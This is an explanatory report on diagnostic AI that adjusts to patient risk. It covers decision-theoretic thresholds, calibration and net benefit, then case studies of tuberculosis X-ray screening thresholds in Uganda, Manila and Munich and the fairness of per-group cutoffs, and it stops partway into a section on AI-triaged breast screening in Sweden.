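# Diagnostic AI that adjusts to patient risk, and the evidence needed to show that it is safe

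## How a diagnostic system can take a patient's risk into account

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, blood results or a description of symptoms, and estimates what disease the patient may have. Clinicians use it to read scans, to spot hospital patients who are getting worse and to identify who needs a specialist. Some of this software works the same way for every patient, while a risk-adjusting system changes its behaviour according to the patient's risk. For people who are more likely to be ill, it might flag disease at a lower score, send their scans to an extra doctor or give them more urgent advice.

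Health statisticians use "risk adjustment" to mean something different. When they compare death rates at two heart surgery units, they correct for the fact that one unit operates on sicker patients, and this doesn't change anyone's care. A diagnostic system can also adjust to risk without being a learning system, which is one whose model or rules change after release. For example, a program that flags a scan at a score of 0.3 in people over 65 and at 0.5 in everyone else adjusts to risk even if its rule stays fixed for ten years. The maker of a learning system might retrain it every month and still apply the same cutoff to every scan.

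### What the software returns

Most systems built to recognise a particular disease return a number. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* (Al Fartousi, Buscot and Gernhardt, 2026) tested Diagnocat, a commercial product that reads three-dimensional X-rays of teeth. For every tooth with a root filling, the software gave each possible finding a score between 0.00 and 0.99, and a score of 0.50 or more counted as positive. The manufacturer had set this threshold, which is the score or probability at which a system changes what it does, for example from "clear" to "refer". Among 358 teeth, Diagnocat at 0.50 detected 69.6% of the cases in which a dentist had left a root canal unfilled. When the researchers changed the threshold to suit their data, the figure rose to 97.5%, although the image analysis was the same.

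Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. For a model that estimates the probability of disease, both depend on the threshold, the probability at which a patient is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that uses age, a blood marker and ultrasound features to estimate how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 97% of the malignant tumours and cleared 70% of the benign ones. At 50%, it flagged 76% and cleared 90%.

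Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, return text instead. A user can ask one how confident it is, but the answer doesn't give the probability that a particular patient has a particular disease, which a threshold needs. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, in which each model also stated its confidence. GPT-5, the newest of the five, got 82% to 84% right and reported confidence slightly below that. The other four models' confidence matched their accuracy less well, and when the researchers removed the correct option, some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. Even GPT-5's figure is only the chance that its answer to an exam question is right.

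### Likely to be ill, or badly hurt by a miss

"Patient risk" can mean how likely a patient is to have a disease, or how badly the patient would be harmed if the disease went unnoticed. The two often go together, as in old age, but they call for different adjustments.

The prior probability is the chance that a patient has the disease before anyone reads the test or scan, and the same result can mean different things for patients whose prior probabilities differ. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CA125, a protein that ovarian cancer can raise in the blood. A level of 38 units per millilitre implies a 0.6% risk of ovarian cancer in a woman of 45 and a 3.1% risk in a woman of 70. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England and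 Wales, bases most of its advice on urgent cancer referral on a risk of 3%, a threshold that only the older woman would meet.

A patient's risk also depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis would do. Suppose two people each have a 3% chance of pneumonia. One is a healthy 25-year-old who will come back if the cough gets worse, and the other is on chemotherapy that suppresses the immune system. A missed infection is far more dangerous for the patient on chemotherapy. NICE's 3% threshold for suspected cancer has exceptions, including cancers in children and young people. These exceptions make sense if harm counts as well as probability, because a child whose cancer is missed can lose decades of life.

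### From the cost of errors to a threshold

NICE's 3% came from clinical consensus, which weighed earlier diagnosis against an overburdened health service and needless anxiety. Decision theory turns that kind of weighing into a formula. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, each measured as the extra harm compared with the right decision for that patient. If the system flags the patient, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the flag is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. If it clears the patient, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

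p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Wynants and colleagues apply the rule to ADNEX. They estimate that 95 in 100 women with an undetected ovarian cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 in 100 whose cancer is detected, so missing 100 cancers leads to 80 more cases of death or severe illness. Surgery on a benign tumour seriously harms about 5 in 100 women. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, far below the 50% that a layperson might expect.

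The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Clinicians can disagree widely on such ratios. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that the thresholds clinicians from several countries considered reasonable for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated properly at a 5% threshold, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

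Researchers often avoid the argument by letting a computer find the cutoff that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. A cutoff chosen this way also varies from one sample of patients to the next, so Diagnocat's 97.5% may well be lower in other patients.

Once a threshold is set, net benefit measures how well a system does at it:

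net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the threshold, n the number of patients, TP the number of sick patients flagged and FP the number of healthy ones flagged. The fraction p/(1 − p) equals C_FP / C_FN, so the formula adds each sick patient flagged and subtracts each false alarm weighted by that fraction. A system is useful at that threshold only if it scores higher than both flagging nobody, which scores zero, and flagging everybody.

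Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, using a risk threshold of 10%. The model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Major surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more false alarms. This gain is modest, even though the model separates the two kinds of tumour very well, because operating on everyone is already a fairly good policy when half the patients have cancer.

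### Two cutoffs and two groups of patients

Invented numbers can illustrate the case for treating groups differently. Suppose a scan-reading system has two cutoffs. Cutoff A gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Cutoff B is lower and gives 98% sensitivity and 70% specificity. A clinic can apply either cutoff to each of two groups of 1,000 patients, one with a 1% prior probability of disease and the other with a 20% prior probability. The clinic considers one missed case as bad as 50 false alarms.

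| Prior probability | Cutoff | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Total harm, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 9 | 1 | 99 | 149 |
| 1% | B | 9.8 | 0.2 | 297 | 307 |
| 20% | A | 180 | 20 | 80 | 1,080 |
| 20% | B | 196 | 4 | 240 | 440 |

In the low-risk group, moving from A to B finds 0.8 more cases and raises 198 more false alarms. That is about 250 false alarms for each extra case, five times as many as the clinic will accept. In the high-risk group, the same move finds 16 more cases and raises 160 more false alarms, or ten for each extra case, which is well within the clinic's limit. A therefore suits the low-risk group and B the high-risk group. With these figures, the better choice changes from A to B at a prior probability of a little under 5%.

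In the high-risk group, cutoff A does more harm than flagging everyone, even though it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Flagging all 1,000 patients without the software would produce 800 false alarms and no misses, for a total harm of 800, compared with 1,080 for A. A does worse because the patients it clears still have a 2.7% chance of disease, which is too high to leave them unflagged when a miss does so much more harm than a false alarm.

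In real systems too, flags are less often correct when the disease is rarer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for software that spots early cancerous change in Barrett's oesophagus, an alteration of the lower gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers scored each entry at the cutoff where it caught 90% of the abnormal images. In the full test set, where about one image in eight was abnormal, 32% of the best entry's flags were correct. When the organisers resampled the images to one abnormal for every hundred normal, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups, 3.5% of its flags were correct, and none of the eleven entries reached 4%.

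### When one threshold is enough

Separate cutoffs for separate groups often compensate for a score that leaves something out, such as the patient's prior risk. In the worked example, the patients whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, so that B flags them and A does not, make up 8% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. In the low-risk group that comes to 0.8 sick people among about 199, a probability of 0.4%. In the high-risk group it comes to 16 among 176, or 9%. The clinic counts a missed case as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts its threshold at 1 / (1 + 50), about 2%. A system that reported the probability itself, with the prior included, would clear the 0.4% patients and flag the 9% patients with that single threshold. It would still adjust to risk, because the same scan would lead to different advice for different people.

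*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) proves that one risk threshold gives the best decision for each person if the estimated risk is the true risk and each type of error is equally bad for everyone. The result is general, though the paper's examples are courts and banks. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves a related result for groups. When scores are calibrated within each group, the best threshold is the same for all groups and depends only on how bad each of the two types of error is.

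Such a system must be calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match observed risks. Among patients whom a calibrated system puts at 10%, about one in ten has the disease. A system can rank sick patients above healthy ones and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the ranking or the area under the ROC curve, the standard measure of ranking. But every woman would then fall below the 10% threshold, and the model would advise against major surgery for all of them.

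A system can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for important groups of patients. Suppose it estimates a 2% risk of illness for each patient in a mixed group, and 2% of them are ill, but the rate is 0.5% among the young and 6% among the old. The estimate is right on average but too high for the young and too low for the old, which can make the advice wrong for both. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics unachievable in practice, and suggest checking it in chosen subgroups instead. For a system that adjusts to risk, the natural subgroups to check are the ones it treats differently.

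Moving a model to a new setting is a common cause of poor calibration. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks, then varied how common each condition was in the test images. Calibration worsened as the mix of conditions moved further from that in the development data, and cutoffs tuned on the development data no longer worked well. The researchers could correct most of this using only an estimate of how common each condition would be in the new setting.

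A diagnostic system can correct a probability for a new population by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A patient with a 9% probability of disease where the prior is 20% has odds of about 1 to 10. Where the prior is 1%, the multiplier is (1/99) / (1/4), about 0.04, and the patient's probability drops to 0.4%, as in the example above. The calculation assumes that the disease looks the same in both populations. If the low-risk population has earlier and fainter disease, the corrected probability will be wrong too. Godau and colleagues also tested imbalances only up to ten to one, much milder than the 99 to one in screening for a disease that one person in a hundred has.

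Even when a system's probabilities are calibrated, a missed diagnosis can harm some patients more than others. If a miss in a patient on chemotherapy is judged as bad as 300 false alarms rather than 50, that patient's threshold falls from 2% to 0.3%, so a probability of 0.4% is enough for a flag. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences can justify separate thresholds, and add that limited resources and effects on other people also complicate the single-threshold rule. Both complications are common in medicine, where a false alarm does more harm if it lengthens a long waiting list, and a missed infection can spread.

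Separate cutoffs are also useful in practice. Many products return a score that nobody has calibrated for the clinic using it, and the clinic may be unable to recalibrate it. A cutoff for each group, chosen from local data, may then be the best available substitute.

### What can change with a patient's risk

The threshold for flagging a patient is the simplest thing to vary, and tuberculosis screening programmes can set a separate one for each group of patients. The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what the flag leads to. Wynants and colleagues note that a decision to operate needs a higher threshold than a decision to order a magnetic resonance scan. Nicholson and colleagues make the same point about cancer referral, where a cheap and nearly harmless test such as a chest X-ray could justify a lower threshold than an endoscopy. A system with several possible actions has several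 thresholds, which divide patients into risk bands, groups with similar risk that the system handles in the same way. In one study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, women at higher estimated risk of ovarian cancer go straight to urgent referral, and those at "low-but-not-no" risk have an ultrasound first.

Grouping patients into risk bands discards information. If one band ends at 3%, women with risks of 2.9% and 3.1% get different care, while women at 3% and 30% may get the same care. The average risk in a wide band can also be misleading for people near its edges. Nicholson and colleagues report that 9% of women with a CA125 level of 35 or more have ovarian cancer, but a woman whose level is exactly 35 has a risk of only 1%. Wynants and colleagues prefer that doctors and patients discuss the estimated risk itself when there is time, but accept bands for emergencies.

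Risk can also determine how much human review a case gets. In Swedish breast screening, the AI's score determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Risk can also determine who makes the decision, as with skin cancer software that discharges low-risk patients without a doctor. In unclear cases, a system may defer, which means it gives no diagnosis and passes the case to a person. The share of cases it decides itself is called its coverage.

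The threshold rule also covers when to defer to a doctor. In this example, a miss still has a penalty of 50 and a false alarm 1, a doctor's review has a penalty of 0.3, and, for simplicity, the doctor is always right. For a patient with probability p of disease, the average penalty is 50p for clearing, 1 − p for flagging and 0.3 for review. The system should therefore clear the patient alone when p is below 0.6%, flag alone when p is above 70%, and defer in between. For the patient on chemotherapy, with a penalty of 300 for a miss, it may clear alone only below 0.1%. The system decides fewer cases alone as the harm of a miss grows. If doctors also make mistakes, the range in which deferral is the best choice is narrower.

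A system can also vary whether it interrupts the clinician. Sepsis alerts, which warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, appear when a score passes a threshold, and a language model used in Kenyan clinics interrupts only for serious concerns. Chatbots that advise the public vary the urgency of their advice, from home care to calling an ambulance. Advising less urgent care than the patient needs is called under-triage, and advising more urgent care than needed is called over-triage.

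Lastly, risk can determine when testing stops, which matters most for diagnostic agents, AI systems that order one test after another. A further test is worthwhile only if some result could change what happens next. A positive result at cutoff A multiplies a patient's odds of disease by nine, since A flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. It would raise a 0.1% risk to 0.9%, still short of the 2% threshold, so the scan could not change the decision and the patient can do without it. For the chemotherapy patient, whose threshold is 0.3%, the same scan could change the decision.

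### What the evidence has to establish

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer may present this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For a system that adjusts to patient risk, the argument has to support three claims.

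One claim is that the system puts patients in the right band. This depends largely on calibration in the groups and places where the system will be used, and developers' own tests are a poor guide to it. External validation means testing a system on patients from places or periods that played no part in building it. One team in the Barrett's competition reported an average area under the ROC curve of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, from cross-validation on the training images, which came from two Dutch centres. The model scored 0.77 on the organisers' separate development set. ADNEX kept its ability to rank patients by risk when it was tested on new patients, but those patients had 23% more cancers than it predicted. *From explainability to clinical actionability* (Wu, Cai and Li, 2026), a review of AI for hormonal and metabolic disease, found that external validation was inconsistent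 and that calibration was reported less often than ranking.

The errors within each risk band must also be acceptable, and an overall figure can hide the fact that they are not. If the clinic in the worked example uses A for its low-risk patients and B for its high-risk ones, it finds 205 of 210 cases, a sensitivity of almost 98%, but sensitivity in the low-risk group is still 90%. Evidence is also scarcest for low-risk bands. At a prior probability of 1%, a study needs about 10,000 patients to include 100 sick ones. Even if 3,000 people whom a system has cleared all turn out to be healthy, the true rate of misses could be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Because people with a clear result rarely have a biopsy, many misses are discovered late or never reported to the developer.

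The remaining claim is that people respond to the output as the designers intended. Many misjudge what a flag means in a low-risk group. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in women of whom 1% have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease, but people tend to neglect the 1% when they judge such a result. A clinician who makes this mistake will order too many biopsies. One who has seen many false alarms may instead stop paying attention, a danger that Jaspers and colleagues identify in using the systems entered in their competition at high sensitivity. Measuring accuracy on stored scans cannot reveal either response, so researchers have to watch clinicians and patients use the system, and preferably compare their decisions with those of people who work without it.

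## Tuberculosis screening: choosing a threshold for each group of patients

Tuberculosis kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent. More than ten million people fall ill with it each year, and health authorities never learn of over three million of them. Many have no cough or fever, so screening programmes look for them by taking chest X-rays at markets, bus stations and clinics. Countries with a lot of tuberculosis tend to have few radiologists, and their programmes increasingly use software to read the X-rays.

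This software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), scores each X-ray from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product. A higher score means that the lungs look more like those of someone with tuberculosis. The programme asks anyone whose score reaches its threshold to cough up sputum, which a laboratory tests for the bacteria, usually with a molecular test called Xpert. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary sputum test, which is a small burden for the patient but a real one for a laboratory that can run only a few dozen a day. A missed case leaves someone ill and able to infect others.

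The score is not the probability that a person has tuberculosis. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened around Kampala, Uganda, with a product called qXR. Among those who gave sputum, 2.9% of people who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 tested positive, compared with 23.7% of people who scored 0.9 or more.

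### What the World Health Organization recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) advised in its tuberculosis screening guideline that programmes may use this software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the same wording in a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice from a European HIV patient group. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it calls for a confirmatory test before anyone starts treatment.

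Neither the 2021 guideline nor the 2025 approval sets a threshold, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Beyond overall accuracy*. WHO expects each programme to find its own, and WHO's tropical disease research unit publishes a toolkit for doing so. The unit advises programmes to start by screening without the software, until they have enough sputum results to work out what each possible threshold would have caught. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, call this the most rigorous method available, but say it amounts to a full research study, which some programmes cannot afford.

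WHO's accuracy targets are at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a test used on people who already have symptoms, and at least 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity for a high-sensitivity test used to screen the general population.

### Products and versions are not interchangeable

In 2021 Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership and colleagues tested five products on 23,954 X-rays from screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. AuntMinnie's *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries* reported that all five outperformed experienced local radiologists and could have halved the number of Xpert tests, but only two met WHO's target. Accuracy also varied between products in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven products on X-rays of 3,901 adults in seven countries who had been coughing for at least two weeks. With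 each product's threshold set to catch 90% of cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%, and three products reached 70%.

A score of 0.5 also means different things in different products. Chen and colleagues describe a South African comparison of 12 products in which a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities ranging from below 50% to 89.1%.

Even an update to the same product can make an existing threshold unsuitable. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran an older and a newer version of one product on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive sputum test. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version had a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 45.8%. The newer version gave higher scores to people with and without tuberculosis, so at the same threshold its sensitivity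 was 96.4% and its specificity 23.1%. A programme that installed the update without changing its threshold would have run 36% more sputum tests to find 7% more cases. Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought the newer version back to 90.4% sensitivity, with a specificity of 43.2%.

Most of the people in this test had X-rays that a radiologist had already judged suspicious, so both specificities are lower than a programme would see in the general population. The shift in scores matters more to a programme than these specificities, and the makers had given little guidance about it. In draft requirements, WHO (2024) asks manufacturers to state the exact version of their software and to justify any evidence from an earlier version.

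### One threshold, different errors

People who have had tuberculosis often have scarred lungs, which can look like active disease. Chen and colleagues report that in the South African comparison, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 cleared 87.3% of healthy people who had never had tuberculosis, but only 37.3% of those who had.

HIV tends to cause the opposite error, because a weakened immune system can leave fewer typical signs on the X-ray. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, recruited 1,978 adults in Zambia to test a system built by Google. Its sensitivity was 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it, and its specificity was 72% and 65%, respectively. In an earlier pooled analysis, two products were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, while a third showed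 no clear difference.

In Uganda, about 0.8% of people aged 40 and over had tuberculosis, compared with 0.7% of younger people. But 26% of the older group scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9% of the younger group, probably because other lung conditions become more common with age. Among people who scored at least 0.1 and gave sputum, 3.6% of the older group tested positive, compared with 9.7% of the younger group.

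Changing the threshold can solve only part of this problem. In the seven-country comparison, separate thresholds evened out many of the differences between countries and groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over or people with earlier tuberculosis. A different threshold can't help much when the X-ray itself is poor at distinguishing sick people from healthy ones. For people with HIV who have symptoms or are seriously ill, WHO recommends a molecular test and a urine test straight away. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay testing in these patients. These patients are more likely to have tuberculosis, and a missed diagnosis does them more harm.

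### Setting a threshold in Manila

Carnimeo and colleagues describe how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières chose a threshold for a mobile X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded and very poor district of Manila. The truck used CAD4TB, software that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. Before the team introduced it, radiologists on the truck had sent 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and found that the 224th highest score was 27. A threshold of 27 would have kept the number of tests the same. The team started at 25 to miss fewer people with tuberculosis, and planned to raise the threshold if necessary.

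The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the programme could refer at most 35% of those screened. In the first two weeks, 37.5% were referred at a threshold of 25, so the team raised it to 28. Eight months later, they had enough sputum results to compare the yield at different thresholds. The table below uses their counts for people who scored 28 or more.

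| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Extra tests, compared with the row above | Extra cases | Tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (maker's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | | | |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 215 | 39 | 6 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 402 | 7 | 57 |

The maker's threshold would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases, which the team considered unacceptable. Each step down from 60 finds more cases, but each extra case takes more tests to find. The team moved from 28 to 32, which missed seven more cases and saved 402 tests, or about 57 for each case missed. With these figures, the threshold rule from the previous section leads to the same choice if the limit is 50 tests per case found, or a 2% chance of disease.

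The counts leave out people who scored below 28, because they gave sputum only if they had symptoms. Nobody knows how many cases the software missed among those without symptoms, so the 340 cases are not a complete total. The programme also had no reliable HIV data, so it could not check whether a threshold of 32 suited people with HIV.

### Separate thresholds for men, women, young and old

Sung and colleagues applied the same limit of 50 tests per case to four groups in Uganda. For each group they fitted a curve showing how the chance of a positive sputum test rose with the score, and set the threshold at the score where that chance reached 2%. The thresholds were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for men aged 40 and over, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. Under these rules, a man of 30 who scored 0.5 would give sputum, but a woman of 60 who scored 0.8 would not.

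The researchers then compared the four thresholds with a single threshold of 0.65, which cleared the same share of healthy people, 96.1%. Sensitivity was 76.9% with four thresholds and 75.0% with one, so the programme would find about two more people for every hundred with tuberculosis. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). When the researchers set the limit at 100 tests per case, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Thresholds that varied by age alone did not reliably help. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the gain in the same people, which tends to overstate the gain.

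The sensitivities also depend on a guess about the roughly 83% of people screened who scored below 0.1, because the study did not test their sputum. The researchers assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, or about 44 people, compared with the 382 cases the study found. If the true rate were 0.3%, Uganda's national average, about 132 of them would have had tuberculosis, and the sensitivity of the usual 0.5 threshold would fall from 79% to 66%. Separate thresholds were better by about two points under either assumption.

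### Hospital patients and outpatients in Munich

Tuberculosis programmes can at least change their thresholds, whereas makers of hospital X-ray software often fix them. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) tested what a hospital could gain by setting its own. At a university hospital in Munich, they used a system, not yet on the market, that looks for fluid around the lung, signs of pneumonia, collapsed lung and nodules (small spots that may be cancer).

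The researchers measured sensitivity at each threshold on 563 X-rays, many of them abnormal, that six radiologists had read. Then they ran the system on 15,786 routine X-rays from 2018 to count how many inpatients and how many outpatients each threshold would flag. For each group, they lowered the threshold until a further one-point rise in sensitivity would flag more than one extra patient in every hundred. Finally, another radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays so they could compare the new thresholds with those set by the system's maker.

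For nodules in inpatients, the method raised the threshold from 0.089 to 0.186. Accuracy, the share of X-rays classified correctly, rose from 69.5% to 82.5%. The system found 10 of 11 nodules at both thresholds, while false alarms fell from about 60 to 34. This is a useful improvement, but with so few nodules the study can't exclude a loss of sensitivity. Accuracy is also a poor guide when disease is rary, because a system that never flagged a nodule would have been right for 94.5% of these patients.

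In outpatients, the same method lowered the threshold to 0.022. The system then found 15 of 16 nodules instead of 13, but it raised about 83 more false alarms, and its accuracy for nodules fell from 78.0% to 37.5%. It would have flagged 65% of all outpatients.

The stopping rule explains part of this result. When flagging another 1% of all patients finds only another 1% of the sick ones, the extra patients are no more likely to be ill than the average patient. The rule therefore allows more false alarms per case when the condition is rarer, and it does not factor in how harmful a miss would be. Rudolph and colleagues treat their thresholds as the upper limit of reasonable sensitivity. A hospital would still need to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more nodule, given that some lead to a needless computed tomography scan.

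### Whose weighing of the errors?

Kathleen Creel, an ethicist at Stanford, and her co-authors argue that this decision should not be built into the software, a position explained in Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022). Any threshold trades off needless procedures against missed disease, and patients differ in which they fear more. If the software recommends follow-up whenever the chance of cancer exceeds, for example, 80%, its programmers have made that trade-off for everyone, and the doctor may see neither the threshold nor the probability.

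The threshold rule depends on how bad a miss and a false alarm would be, which is partly for the patient to judge. Creel and colleagues considered letting the software set a personal threshold from the patient's stated values, but this leaves out the doctor, and patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected it. Creel and colleagues instead propose that the software report the probability and that the doctor weigh it with the patient, using a short questionnaire about how the patient feels about each kind of error.

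The argument for letting patients' preferences set the threshold is strongest where the patient bears most of the consequences. A false alarm over a lung nodule can lead to a biopsy, and the patient has an obvious claim to decide whether that risk is worth taking. After a false alarm in tuberculosis screening, the patient only has to cough into a cup, and the burden falls mostly on the laboratory and on other people waiting for results. A miss also endangers the patient's family and neighbours. One person's fear of a missed diagnosis is a weak reason to give that person a test that would be more likely to find disease in someone else.

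The proposal also needs a probability that doctors can trust. In Uganda, a qXR score of 0.5 meant about a 3% chance of tuberculosis, so a doctor who read it as 50% would greatly overestimate the risk. Reporting the probability also lets the doctor choose the threshold, and the doctor may not use the patient's values either. The questionnaire is meant to prevent this, but people's answers about hypothetical surgery may not match what they want once they have a real result.

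Staff on a truck that screens 87 people a day have no time for such conversations, and Sung and colleagues note that mass screening usually has to rely on simple criteria. Staff in the Manila programme could still refer patients whom the software had cleared, and interviews suggested that they trusted the software more once they had seen the data and knew that the threshold could change. Rudolph and colleagues warn that before adjusting an approved product, hospitals in Europe must check that regulations allow it.

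### When separate thresholds are fair

Two reasonable ideas of fairness can conflict in tuberculosis screening. In Uganda, men had about four times as much tuberculosis as women, so the same score meant a higher chance of disease in men. Among people who scored between 0.4 and 0.49, 3.2% of men and 1.2% of women tested positive. To test everyone with at least a 2% chance of tuberculosis, a programme would need a higher threshold for women than for men (0.81 against 0.52 when the researchers varied it by sex alone). But in several studies the software missed a larger share of the women who had tuberculosis. In one study cited by Chen and colleagues, its sensitivity was 88% in women and 98% in men. To miss the same share of cases in each sex, a programme there would have to use a lower threshold for women.

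Setting each group's score threshold at the same level of risk finds the most cases for a fixed number of tests, which is Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single risk threshold. But it can miss more cases in some groups. In Uganda, using separate score thresholds raised the threshold for women of 40 and over from 0.65 to 0.89. Among women of all ages who tested positive, 30 of 93 had scored below 0.9, so the higher threshold could miss about a third of the cases in older women if their scores are similar. Chen and colleagues judge fairness by whether the misses and unnecessary tests in each group are acceptable given the resources, rather than by whether error rates are equal, and they want the affected communities to have a say in that.

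Separate thresholds are easiest to defend when they correct a known difference in what the score means, such as the higher scores of older people with other lung disease. They are much harder to defend when the data behind them are biased. Every threshold in the Manila and Ugandan studies rests on sputum tests, which miss cases. In a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, a single routine Xpert test found 7 of 23 cases. If the test misses more disease in one group than in another, that group looks healthier than it is. The programme then sets a higher threshold for the group, tests fewer of its members and finds fewer cases, which seems to confirm the threshold. People with HIV are particularly likely to be affected, because their sputum often contains few bacteria. Xpert can also make people who have had tuberculosis before look sicker than they are, because it sometimes stays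 positive for years after a cure.

A group label can also be a proxy for other factors. Screening may find more tuberculosis in men because of their work or smoking, or because sick women are less likely to come to the truck, and each explanation would call for a different remedy. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking results by sex, but not automatically setting separate thresholds if they differ. Results from small groups are also noisy. Among Ugandan women, 1 of 156 who scored between 0.7 and 0.79 tested positive, compared with 7 of 380 who scored between 0.3 and 0.39. A few more cases could easily shift a threshold based on numbers like these.

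Instead of dividing patients into groups, a programme could combine the score with age, sex, HIV status and earlier tuberculosis in one estimate of risk. Chen and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis in which this raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity, though nobody has yet tested a fixed version of the model on new patients. The model would also learn from the same sputum results, so it would have the same bias. To find out how many cases a threshold misses in each group, Chen and colleagues suggest testing the sputum of a random sample of people whom the software has cleared. That is expensive, because if 0.1% of them have tuberculosis, 10,000 tests would find about ten cases and would take the Manila laboratory eleven months at 30 samples a day.

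## Breast screening in Sweden: one radiologist or two, depending on the AI's score

Researchers in southern Sweden have used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Breast screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. An earlier pooled analysis found that the second reader detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 extra readings. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so programmes would like to reserve the second reading for the scans where it is most likely to help.

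The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a rule that used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, on a scale set so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score.

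| AI score | Radiologists who read the scan | Marks on suspicious areas | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No | None |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes | None |
| 10 | Two | Yes | None |
| 10, in the highest 1% of all scans | Two | Yes | Call the woman back unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

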